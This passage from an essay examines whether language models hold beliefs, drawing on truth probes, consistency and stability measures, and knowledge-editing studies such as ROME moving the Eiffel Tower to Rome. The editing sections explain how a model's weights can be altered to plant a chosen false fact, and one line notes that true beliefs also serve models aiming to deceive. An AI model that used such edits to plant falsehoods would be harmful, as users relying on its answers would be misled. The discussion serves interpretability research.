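The loss doesn't depend on which statements are true, however. It stays the same if we swap the two outputs, so 0.2 for the statement and 0.9 for its negation also gives a loss of 0.05. We can make this swap for any selection of pairs. With only ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, all with the same loss, and just one of them labels exactly the true statements as true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites a proof that for every probe of this kind, there is another, arbitrary probe with an identical loss. A linear probe can't produce all these patterns, which helps, but the pattern that matches truth need not be the easiest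 of the remaining ones to produce.

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of the kind Burns and colleagues had proposed on plain pairs like "the earth orbits the sun" and "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". The losses were close to zero, but accuracy was only between 50 and 57 per cent. The lowest possible accuracy is 50 per cent, because one may choose afterwards which end of the direction to call "true". Four layers from the end, the average output was 0.990 for statements without a negation and 0.012 for statements with one, although about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had used the normalization step that Burns and colleagues included to prevent this, but it did not work.

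### Why negation breaks a probe

Probes trained with labels had trouble with negation as well. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on a dataset of scientific facts that had been left out of their training. Depending on the layer, the probes were right on 81 to 83 per cent of the statements, but on only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions of such facts. They then trained new probes on all the original datasets, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

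A probe that had found nothing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 37 per cent means something was systematically reversing the answers. Bürger and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation. They found that the activations of true and false statements differ along two directions. Along one, true statements are always on the same side. Along the other, affirmative true statements are on one side and negated true statements are on the opposite side.

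With invented numbers, the four kinds of statement might have these positions:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that flips | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, affirmative | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| false, affirmative | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| true, negated | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| false, negated | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements separates its training data best by adding the two. On negated statements the sum has the wrong sign, and the probe classifies the true ones as false. If the training data contains enough negations, only the general direction works for all four rows, and the probe will learn that direction.

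This probably explains most of the failure. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, the 550 negated statements made up only about 3 per cent of the training data, so a probe could nearly ignore them. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on equal numbers of statements about cities and their negations, and the probes were right on 96 to 99 per cent of negated statements about Spanish words. Garg's text classifier performed at chance on the same test. The negation failure shows that a probe can score over 80 per cent on new topics while relying partly on something other than truth, which nobody would have known without testing it on negations. Language models may still have a general truth direction.

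### Properties that fit the same labels

Adding negations to the training data rules out one property that a probe could track instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list many others that would fit the usual datasets equally well, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "asserted in textbooks". Dataset builders need statements that have undisputed labels and that the model has had a chance to learn. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" qualifies, but it is also widely believed and easy to check. True statements that few people believe would help distinguish these properties from truth, but people will dispute their labels. The datasets also contain slips, such as labelling as true the statement that humans have five senses, which people commonly say but which is not clearly correct.

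Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, tested a different rival explanation, the probability the model assigns to an answer. A model can reach the same answer through many wordings, and they call the total probability of these wordings the answer's mass. In a good model, correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so a probe that seems to detect correctness may be detecting mass instead.

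To separate the two, they trained probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, always labelling the correct one as positive. They trained some probes only on agreeing pairs, in which the correct answer had much more mass, and others only on conflicting pairs, in which the wrong answer did. They tested both kinds on the same new questions, using four models and three sets of multiple-choice questions about science, social bias and safety. In all twelve combinations of model and question set, the probes trained on agreeing pairs chose the correct answer more often than ranking by the model's average log-probability did, and the probes trained on conflicting pairs chose it less often than that ranking.

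In a further experiment, they trained the probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one with more mass. On new questions from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, this probe chose the correct answer 70 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for the ranking by log-probability. A probe can therefore score well as a truth probe without having been trained on any correct answers.

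A belief detector should find false beliefs as well as true ones, so a probe that follows the model's own preferences among answers may be closer to measuring belief than one that tracks truth. But a preference among answers isn't necessarily a belief. A model trained on human writing might give a popular misconception a high probability because people often write it down. The probes trained on conflicting pairs resemble a character in Levinstein and Herrmann's paper who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they don't match what he believes.

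Most truth probes also give only two answers, and not everything people say is simply true or false. Lee (2026) wrote 85 sentences in 17 families for *When Language Describes the Impossible*. Each family had four sentences describing something contradictory, paradoxical or puzzling, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and one describing something similar but coherent, such as a square drawn inside a circle. Lee then trained linear probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and tested them only on families left out of their training. The best probe distinguished coherent from incoherent sentences with 79 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Classifiers given only the length or wording of the sentences reached at most 54 per cent.

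Lee trained a second set of probes to predict the model's own verdict, which was often mistaken. The model classified 58 of the 85 sentences as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. The second probes did better, reaching 92 per cent, but that figure is unstable because only 12 of the verdicts were "coherent". For questions about belief, the verdict is the better label because it at least comes from the model rather than from the researcher's opinion.

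A sentence can be false but coherent, as "Rome is the name of a country" is. Lee's sentences were chosen to vary in coherence, so the experiment shows that coherence can also be read from the activations. A probe that only sorts statements into true and false can't capture this. Establishing that falsehood and impossibility have separate directions would require running both kinds of probe on true, false and impossible statements together. It would also require more examples, and the coherent sentences could no longer be the odd ones out in each family.

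### Information, use and content

A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't contain more information about an Othello board than the list of moves does. Finding the information there is therefore not very interesting. A good linear probe also shows that the information is easy to extract. Working out the flips takes more computation than a linear classifier can do, so if one gets 99 per cent of the squares right, the network must have already computed them. The same reasoning applies to facts. When a probe is trained on number comparisons, its training data contains no Spanish words, so what it gets right about Spanish must come from the model.

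How easily a probe can read truth from a network's activations can depend on engineering details. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proves that in its one-layer network, a linear probe can find a direction that separates true from false pairs only if the network includes a step that rescales its activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. (They later proposed four standards of their own for belief.) Decoding tests the first condition but not the second, because a probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used the direction it had found. Li and colleagues therefore tested use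 separately. They replaced the vectors for one beaker with those from another text, and the instructions that the models then wrote usually fitted the altered situation.

Decoding also doesn't show whether a vector would have the same content in a different network. As with the reversed units in Network A, one could build a twin of a language model by reversing the sign of every number in one layer's activation and of every weight applied to those numbers. The twin's output would be the same as the original's. But if a vector were copied from the original into the twin, the later layers would process it as if its signs were reversed, so a vector that led the original to label a statement true might lead the twin to label it false. A probe trained on the original would give the same result in both networks, because the vector is its only input. A probe's accuracy, however high, therefore doesn't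 support the third claim of the apparent conflict, that whatever an observer can read from a part belongs to that part regardless of the rest.

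## Consistency studies: do the decoded answers fit together?

Suppose a probe classifies "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false. An accuracy score counts one right answer and one wrong one, as it would for two unrelated sentences. Davidson would be more worried, because if someone accepts the first sentence and rejects the second, we have reason to doubt that they believe either. Some researchers therefore measure how decoded answers relate to one another, and holists should care more about these results than about accuracy scores.

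### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state inside a language model belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on it. For example, an economist can offer someone a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it doesn't, and see which bet the person takes. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money.

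Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. This is because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. If its performance didn't depend on whether a state was right or wrong, we would gain nothing by calling that state a belief. The standard is closely related to Davidson's principle of charity, and like that principle it applies only to suitable questions, since an interpreter starts with the speaker's beliefs about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy.

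The philosopher David Lewis had a different principle of charity, on which an interpreter should ascribe even the mistakes they would have made themselves with the same evidence and training. This seems fairer to a model whose training data was full of falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein still choose accuracy, because nobody knows which falsehoods a reader of most of the internet ought to believe. But researchers can't check accuracy on disputed questions, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, and they often want a model's opinion on these questions most.

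Decoded answers are coherent if they are both consistent and rich. They are consistent if they roughly obey logic and probability theory and don't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They are rich if the same decoding method also works on compound sentences. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was French" a probability of 0.8. It should then give "Paris is not in France" 0.1. It should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" at most 0.8, since a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, and at least 0.7, since the chance that at least one part is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The probes that failed on negated sentences don't meet this standard.

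Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. Decision theory and radical interpretation both define a person's beliefs over logical combinations of propositions. A measuring technique should also give the same result when we measure the same thing in slightly different ways. And without some coherence, we couldn't describe the model as having one view of the world. Davidson and Lewis treat coherence as a precondition for having any beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

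We can test whether a probe's answers are coherent without knowing which answers are right. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a probe assigns to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Because the test doesn't check whether the answers are right, coherence alone isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth. A probe that detected what is true in a possible world exactly like ours, except that Paris is in Italy, would give coherent answers, though some of them would be false in our world.

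Use requires the model to rely on the state as a belief when producing its output. In decision theory and everyday psychology, as in Davidson's account, beliefs guide action. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. Use is generally hard to test because we don't know what a model is trying to do. True beliefs help both honest models and models that aim to deceive people.

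Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A probe fails this standard if its direction marks true statements about cities but false statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include the standard for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then have great difficulty reading its beliefs. The standard doesn't come from Davidson or Lewis, and Herrmann and Levinstein say it goes against the spirit of theories on which beliefs need not be inner representations.

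Coherence is the only one of the four criteria that concerns how one belief fits with another. Uniformity also concerns many beliefs, but it requires only that they share a format, just as light switches can all work the same way without affecting one another.

### What a premise does to a hypothesis

Herrmann and Levinstein apply coherence to a model's beliefs at a single time, and they leave open how those beliefs should change as the model reads. The standard rule for people is conditionalization. On learning Q, a person's new confidence in H should equal their old confidence in H given Q:

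P_new(H) = P_old(H | Q)

The experiments in *Truth-value judgment in language models* come close to testing this by measuring how a related premise placed before a hypothesis affects a probe's output for that hypothesis.

Some of the prompts contain school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or in June. The prompt then gives one or more premises, for instance that the statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct. It ends with a proposed answer, which either follows from the premises (December) or conflicts with them (June), and the word "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers run both endings through the model and combine the two probe outputs into one probability:

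p = ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)

If the probe outputs 0.8 for the ending "correct" and 0.3 for the ending "incorrect", the probability is ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

Other prompts describe a picture that the model can't see. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". For both sets, the researchers also wrote versions that marked the premises as incorrect, replaced them with unrelated ones, replaced their letters with random letters, or removed them. They trained some probes on prompts without premises and others on prompts whose premises were marked as correct.

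The table gives average probabilities for the science questions in Llama2-7b. Both probes are logistic regressions, each taken from the layer where that kind of probe was most accurate. The first row uses no probe, only the probabilities the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word. The column for prompts without premises averages right and wrong answers together, so a value near 0.5 there doesn't mean the probe performed at chance.

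| Method | Answer follows, premises "correct" | Answer follows, premises "incorrect" | No premises | Answer conflicts, premises "incorrect" | Answer conflicts, premises "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own next word | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Probe trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Probe trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

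The second row is the most interesting because this probe was trained only on questions without premises. When premises were present, its output still rose for answers that followed from them and fell for answers that conflicted with them. The researchers also looked for a layer where a probe did better than chance but was unaffected by the premises, and there didn't seem to be one. The probe's output for a hypothesis therefore depends on the text before it as well as on the hypothesis itself.

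But irrelevant text affected the probes too. The researchers measured this error by dividing the change caused by an irrelevant premise by the change caused by the real one. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 without a premise, 0.80 after the real premise and 0.65 after a string of random letters. The error is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. For the probe in the second row, the average error was 1.04 for random letters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. So nonsense in place of "Fog is made of water droplets" typically moved the probability about as far as the real sentence did. Training with premises reduced the two errors to 0.52 and 0.58, still large for text that should have no effect. The errors weren't consistently lower in the larger Llama2-13b.

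The correct response is less clear when the prompt calls a true premise incorrect. A model could accept the prompt's claim about fog, or it could go by its own information that fog is made of water droplets. Suppose again that the hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.80 after the affirmed premise. If the model accepts the prompt's claim, the probability after the denied premise should be 0.50 or lower. If it goes by its own information, the probability should stay at 0.80. No value meets both standards. A value of 0.60 is one third of the way from 0.50 to 0.80, so its error is 1/3 by the first standard and 2/3 by the second. The study compared two versions of another model, OLMo-7b, and found that the version with extra training to follow instructions went by the prompt more than the other did in its later layers.

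A model has no information of its own about the pictures, so calling a description incorrect should remove or reverse the description's support for the hypothesis, but it mostly didn't. In Llama2-13b, the most accurate logistic-regression probe trained with premises gave an average probability of 0.96 to hypotheses that followed from the description when the prompt called the description correct, and 0.88 when the prompt called it incorrect. On average, a description called incorrect had 91 per cent of the effect of one called correct, in the same direction.

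This looks more like detecting that two sentences belong together than drawing an inference. The probe's training can't fully explain the result. The probe had seen only affirmed descriptions, so it never needed to register whether the prompt affirmed or denied them, but a probe trained without any descriptions gave 0.86 and 0.82. The picture dataset also has a known flaw, in that one can often guess from the hypothesis alone whether it is supposed to follow. Even so, if a person heard that it was incorrect to describe the children as playing in water and became confident that they were wet, that person would not have understood the description.

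In a last experiment, the researchers left the text alone and changed the activations for the premises. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, they moved these activations toward falsehood along the direction a probe had found, then read the hypothesis along the same direction. Answers that followed from the premises became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and answers that conflicted with them became more probable, as consistency requires. The effect is modest, but it shows that where the model places one sentence along the truth direction partly determines where it places another. This is better evidence of a relation between decoded states than anything in the table, because the words stayed the same.

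### Testing all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on single attention heads, several of which run in parallel within each layer.

Large models did well on accuracy and on use, since pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. When the training data covered diverse subjects, the probes found truth directions that were consistent across those subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories of belief. One of these is minimal functionalism, which, roughly, counts a state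 as a belief if it plays a few central parts of a belief's usual causal role.

The models did best on accuracy, usefulness and uniformity, and less well on coherence. This matters to a holist because a state could meet the first three standards even if the model stored each of its answers separately. Still, moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief even for Davidson, who requires beliefs to be only mostly consistent. Some of the incoherence may also come from the probes rather than the models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence partly by applying probes to datasets they weren't trained on. A model with perfectly coherent states would do badly on this test if the probe had learned a slightly wrong direction.

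### How many companions can a belief survive?

Another approach is to measure how stable each belief is given the model's other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use the example of a model that gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability, but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The belief that Oslo is in Norway is less stable than the one about Paris, even though the two look equally strong in isolation.

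Their measure adapts a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On the simplest view of how belief relates to probability, you believe whatever you consider probable enough. Leitgeb adds that the probability must stay high enough when you suppose any other proposition that you don't disbelieve. If you believe that the shop is open, but would stop believing it on the supposition that today is a holiday, and you haven't ruled out that today is a holiday, then your belief is not stable. Dies and colleagues turn this yes-or-no condition into a score with the following steps:

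1. Train a three-way probe. It gives each statement three probabilities, for "true", "false" and "neither", which add up to 1. The training statements for "neither" are about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".
2. Apply the probe to new statements. Those for which "true" is the most probable class count as the model's beliefs. Those for which "neither" is the most probable count as suspended judgments. The two groups together are the non-disbeliefs.
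3. Set a threshold t, equal to the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. With three classes, "true" can be the most probable at little more than one third, so t may be below one half. It ranged from 0.357 to 0.557.
4. For each belief P and each other non-disbelief x, run the sentence "Given x, P." through the model. A second three-way probe estimates the probability that this conditional is true, which serves as Pr(P | x).
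5. Calculate the share of companions under which P stays above the threshold:

stability of P = (number of companions x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of companions x)

The table shows an invented case with five companions. P is "Oslo is in Norway", its probability alone is 0.85, and t is 0.50.

| Companion x | Class of x | Pr(P given x) | Is P still believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen is in Norway | true | 0.82 | yes |
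| Paris is in France | true | 0.74 | yes |
| Surat is in India | true | 0.58 | yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | neither | 0.46 | no |
| Oslo is in Sweden | neither | 0.31 | no |

P passes with three of its five companions, so its stability is 3/5 = 0.6. Under Leitgeb's condition P is unstable, just as it would be if it had failed with only one companion in a thousand. The score distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't measure how far the probability falls. It also gives every companion the same weight, so "Norminsk is in Jamoates" counts as much as "Oslo is in Sweden", though only the second conflicts with P.

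The real calculations are much larger. For statements about cities, the probe ascribed 628 beliefs and 1,212 non-disbeliefs to Llama-3.1-70b. Pairing each belief with the other 1,211 non-disbeliefs gives 628 × 1,211 = 760,508 conditional sentences for one model and one subject.

### What the stability scores predict

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words. Every row of the table except the last gives medians across models or pairs of models.

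| Result | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability of a model's beliefs | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation in stability that a belief's isolated probability explains | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Correlation between two models in the remaining variation | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Models in which less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

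The probability of a belief in isolation thus explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The rest could have been noise, so Dies and colleagues checked whether it was similar across models. For each statement, they subtracted the stability expected from its isolated probability, then correlated the remainders between models. 99.0 per cent of the correlations were positive, so the same statements tended to be unusually fragile in different models.

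The correlations are weak, however, and the agreement may come from the test items. The researchers tested all the models on the same sentences with the same kind of probe. A city with an unfamiliar name, or a word with several meanings, might give unstable results in every model, whatever else that model believed. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis can't separate such effects from relations among a model's own beliefs.

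They also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same isolated probability but different stability, and asked the model whether each statement was true or false. They then objected three times, with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each objection, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its original answer. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.92, then 0.80, the changes would be 0.05, 0.02 and 0.12, and the average movement would be about 0.06. Increases count as well as decreases, so the measure doesn't show whether the model gave in.

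The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was small, between one and three percentage points. Most individual results were uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations. It was entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below zero in one.

This is some evidence that the score measures a real property of the models, because the behavioural test measured movement without a probe. But the objections contained no facts about cities, drugs or words, so the test measured how easily a model's answer moves when someone adds more text. The result therefore doesn't show that relations to particular other beliefs made the fragile beliefs fragile.

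The scores suggest that such relations play only a small part. With an average stability of 0.88 and about 1,200 companions, a typical belief about a city fell below the threshold with roughly 145 of them. Each city appears in only a few statements, so nearly all of those 145 must have been about other cities. "Surat is in India" has no bearing on where Oslo is. If mentioning Surat makes the probe stop classifying the statement about Oslo as true, that is the same kind of error that random letters caused in the premise experiments.

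The way the second probe was trained adds to this problem. Its labels came from a truth table in which "Given x, P" has the same label as P if x is true or "neither", and is "neither" if x is false. So "Given Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway" counts as true. The label depends only on the labels of the two parts, not on whether they are related. The researchers also trained this probe on the same statements as the first one and read both from the same layer. The same method therefore identified both the beliefs and the relations among them, so a defect in how the probes read a statement could look like a relation between two beliefs.

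In a second version, Dies and colleagues used sentences of the form "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from the results. The new scores were much closer to 1, though the ranking of the beliefs was broadly similar. The order of the two halves of the conjunction also affected the results. This violates Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, under which "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same probability in either order.

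### Coherence does not require dependence

Dies and colleagues also tested coherence directly. The truth table implies four rules about the probabilities of x, P and "Given x, P". One is that the conditional can't be more probable than P, because it is true only when P is true. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs obeyed all four rules. But this test counts a tiny violation as much as a large one, and the probabilities came from separate probes, so the low pass rate doesn't show that the answers are far from coherent. Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how much the nine probabilities in each pair (three for each sentence) would have to change to become coherent. The typical change was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words. On this measure, the decoded answers are nearly coherent. But a small change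 can still push a conditional across the threshold, so near-coherence doesn't make the stability scores reliable.

Near-coherence also doesn't show that any belief depends on another. Suppose a model stores its judgments about Oslo and Surat in complete isolation, so that "Given Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" always gets the same probabilities as "Oslo is in Norway":

| Sentence | True | False | Neither |
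|---|---|---|---|
| x: Surat is in India | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| P: Oslo is in Norway | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Given x, P | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

These invented numbers obey all four rules exactly:

- The conditional is no more likely to be true than P (0.90 and 0.90).
- It is no more likely to be false than P (0.06 and 0.06).
- It is at least as likely to be "neither" as x is to be false (0.04 and 0.03).
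- It is no more likely to be "neither" than P's probability of "neither" plus x's probability of "false" (0.04 and 0.07).

A model could therefore pass this test even if its beliefs about cities were independent of one another, as an atomist might picture them. Davidson requires coherence, but he also sets the much stronger condition that a belief has its content because of its place among other beliefs.

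The premise experiments are evidence of dependence, since moving a premise along the truth direction changed how strongly the probe classified the hypothesis as true. But this didn't change what the hypothesis was about, and an atomist can agree that beliefs support one another in this way. If Clouseau begins to doubt that the hotel is closed, he will be less sure that the butler is lying, but the content of his belief will be the same. Comparing the probability of P alone with its probability given x assumes that P has the same content in both cases. To test holism about content, one would have to remove many related beliefs, as Mrs T's illness did, and find out whether what remained was still a belief about Oslo.

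## Intervention studies: changing one belief and checking the others

Mrs T's illness took away the beliefs around a single sentence. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981), Daniel Dennett imagined the reverse case, in which a scientist adds one belief to a healthy brain and leaves the rest alone. He supposes that brains store beliefs as sentences in a code, which the scientist, a "neurocryptographer", has learned to read and write. The scientist rewires the brain of Tom, an only child, to contain the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland".

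### The brother in Cleveland

Tom is sitting in a bar when a friend asks whether he has any brothers or sisters. He says he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom might be startled, ask whose name the friend means, and take it all back. Or he might say he doesn't know the name, deny all knowledge of the man, and still say things like "I am an only child and have an older brother living in Cleveland". Dennett thinks the scientist has failed in both cases, because Tom disowns the sentence as soon as he thinks about it in the first and merely repeats it in the second. Dennett leaves open that a belief could be wired in, but concludes that the scientist would have to wire in many others with it, perhaps indefinitely many, to make it fit with logic and with the rest of Tom's life.

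A footnote adds Joan Straumanis's suggestion to Dennett that Tom might unconsciously invent the missing beliefs, as an oyster forms a pearl around a foreign body. Dennett presents this outcome first in a later video, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, where the patient says that the brother is named Alfonso, drives a taxi, and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. Dennett calls the lesson of the story holism.

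An atomist can say instead that Tom perhaps did have a belief, though it didn't last. People sometimes wake up believing that it's Saturday, remember a meeting at nine, and drop the belief within seconds, but they still believed it until then.

Dennett also chose a belief that conflicts with nearly everything Tom knows about his family. The same essay mentions the claim that Balzac was married in Berditchev, which someone could come to believe without changing much else. Dennett remembers the line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, where a character reads it in a journal. He would give it as his answer if someone offered him a thousand dollars, but he doesn't count it among his beliefs. How many other beliefs should change therefore depends on which belief is added.

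Researchers can now change a language model's answer to one question and check its answers to others. If only the edited answer changes, a holist will say that they have changed a sentence rather than a belief. Many atomists will agree, since even Fodor required a belief to play a part in inference. If the change spreads to the answers that ought to change with it, the edited state has at least some of the causal role that both sides expect a belief to have. If it spreads to unrelated answers, that would suggest that the network doesn't store its propositions separately, or that the editing method can't change them separately. This would count against propositional modularity, but it wouldn't support Davidson, who tied beliefs only to related beliefs, such as beliefs about brothers to beliefs about families.

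### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The best-known edit of this kind changes where a model places the Eiffel Tower. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves such a fact, using a method they call causal tracing. They corrupted the activations for the subject's name, then restored them location by location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. Restoring saved activations, in practice from several neighbouring layers at once, can recover some of the loss.

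Hase and colleagues express the result as a fraction:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

If restoring one activation brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.500, the effect would be (0.500 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54.

Meng and colleagues found that, across 1,000 factual statements, the strong effects in the middle layers occurred at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that the small conventional networks in these layers retrieve facts about the subject as soon as its name is complete.

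Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one weight matrix in such a layer as a memory. The matrix turns a key, which is a vector that identifies the subject, into a value, which is a vector that carries information about it. Moving the tower takes three steps:

1. Find the key by running short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the vectors that enter the matrix at the last token.
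2. Find a new value by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model completes a prompt about the tower's location with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were.
3. Change the matrix so that the old key produces the new value, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

Write W for the old matrix, k\* for the tower's key and v\* for its new value. The full formula includes a correction for the keys that occur in ordinary text. Without that correction, and with a key of length 1, the edited matrix gives any other key k the value

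Wk + (k\*·k)(v\* − Wk\*)

Suppose a value has two entries, one supporting "Paris" and the other "Rome". The tower's value changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a difference of (−1, 1). The Louvre's value is also (1, 0). If k\*·k is 0.1 for the Louvre's key, its new value is (0.9, 0.1), which still favors Paris. If k\*·k is 0.6, the new value is (0.4, 0.6), which favors Rome. At this point in the network, an edit also changes the values of other subjects with similar keys, whether or not the facts are logically connected.

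An edit can also spread through the later layers, which receive the new value and combine it with other information. This seems to have happened in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model completed a sentence about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower with a train journey to Rome, and it placed the tower across from the Vatican, although the edit specified neither of these consequences.

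Meng and colleagues assembled 21,919 false statements, with rewordings and related prompts, to measure such effects. The table gives some of their results for GPT-J. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, such as the Louvre when the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location.

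| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Further training on the statement | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Further training with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

All three methods changed the edited statement almost every time. But when further training was limited in how much it could change the weights, fewer than half of the rewordings changed too, which resembles Tom repeating his sentence. Without the limit, further training changed the model's answers about the location of the tower and of nearly everything like it. ROME did well both at changing the rewordings and at leaving similar things unchanged, so a small change to one matrix can alter a model's answers about a single fact across many wordings.

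### Does tracing show where a fact is?

Tracing picked out the middle layers and editing worked there, which looks like good evidence that those layers stored the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this inference on 652 facts for which GPT-J gave the correct answer. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and edited the fact at the same layers. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest increase possible. An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.99 scores 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

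Edit success had little relation to where tracing found a fact, although the two should match if editing works by replacing a stored fact. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Many facts also seemed to be outside the layers that editing methods normally change, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

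Part of the reason may be that ROME almost always works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success to explain within any one layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed a version of the editing task to match tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit restores the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

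A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old belief was stored in the edited weights. The edit may instead override the belief at a later stage of processing, which would work wherever the belief was stored. Like the hand-made weights that added "Fish have eggs" to Network A, ROME shows that a network can gain one proposition through a small local change. It doesn't show whether the network's own training stored propositions that way.

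### What else moves to Rome

Rewording a prompt tests whether a model has the same fact under another description. A harder test is whether the model also accepts the fact's consequences, which Roi Cohen and colleagues called "ripple effects" in the title of a 2023 paper. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is no longer in Paris, and Rome has one more landmark.

A LessWrong post, *But is it really in Rome?*, tried such prompts on edited models, mostly GPT-2. When a prompt named the Eiffel Tower, the model put it in Rome. When a prompt started from Rome and left the model to supply the tower's name, the model wrote about the Colosseum, as it would have before the edit. When a prompt asked about Paris, the model still placed the Eiffel Tower there. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave English when the prompt contained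 her name, but French when the prompt described her through one of her films.

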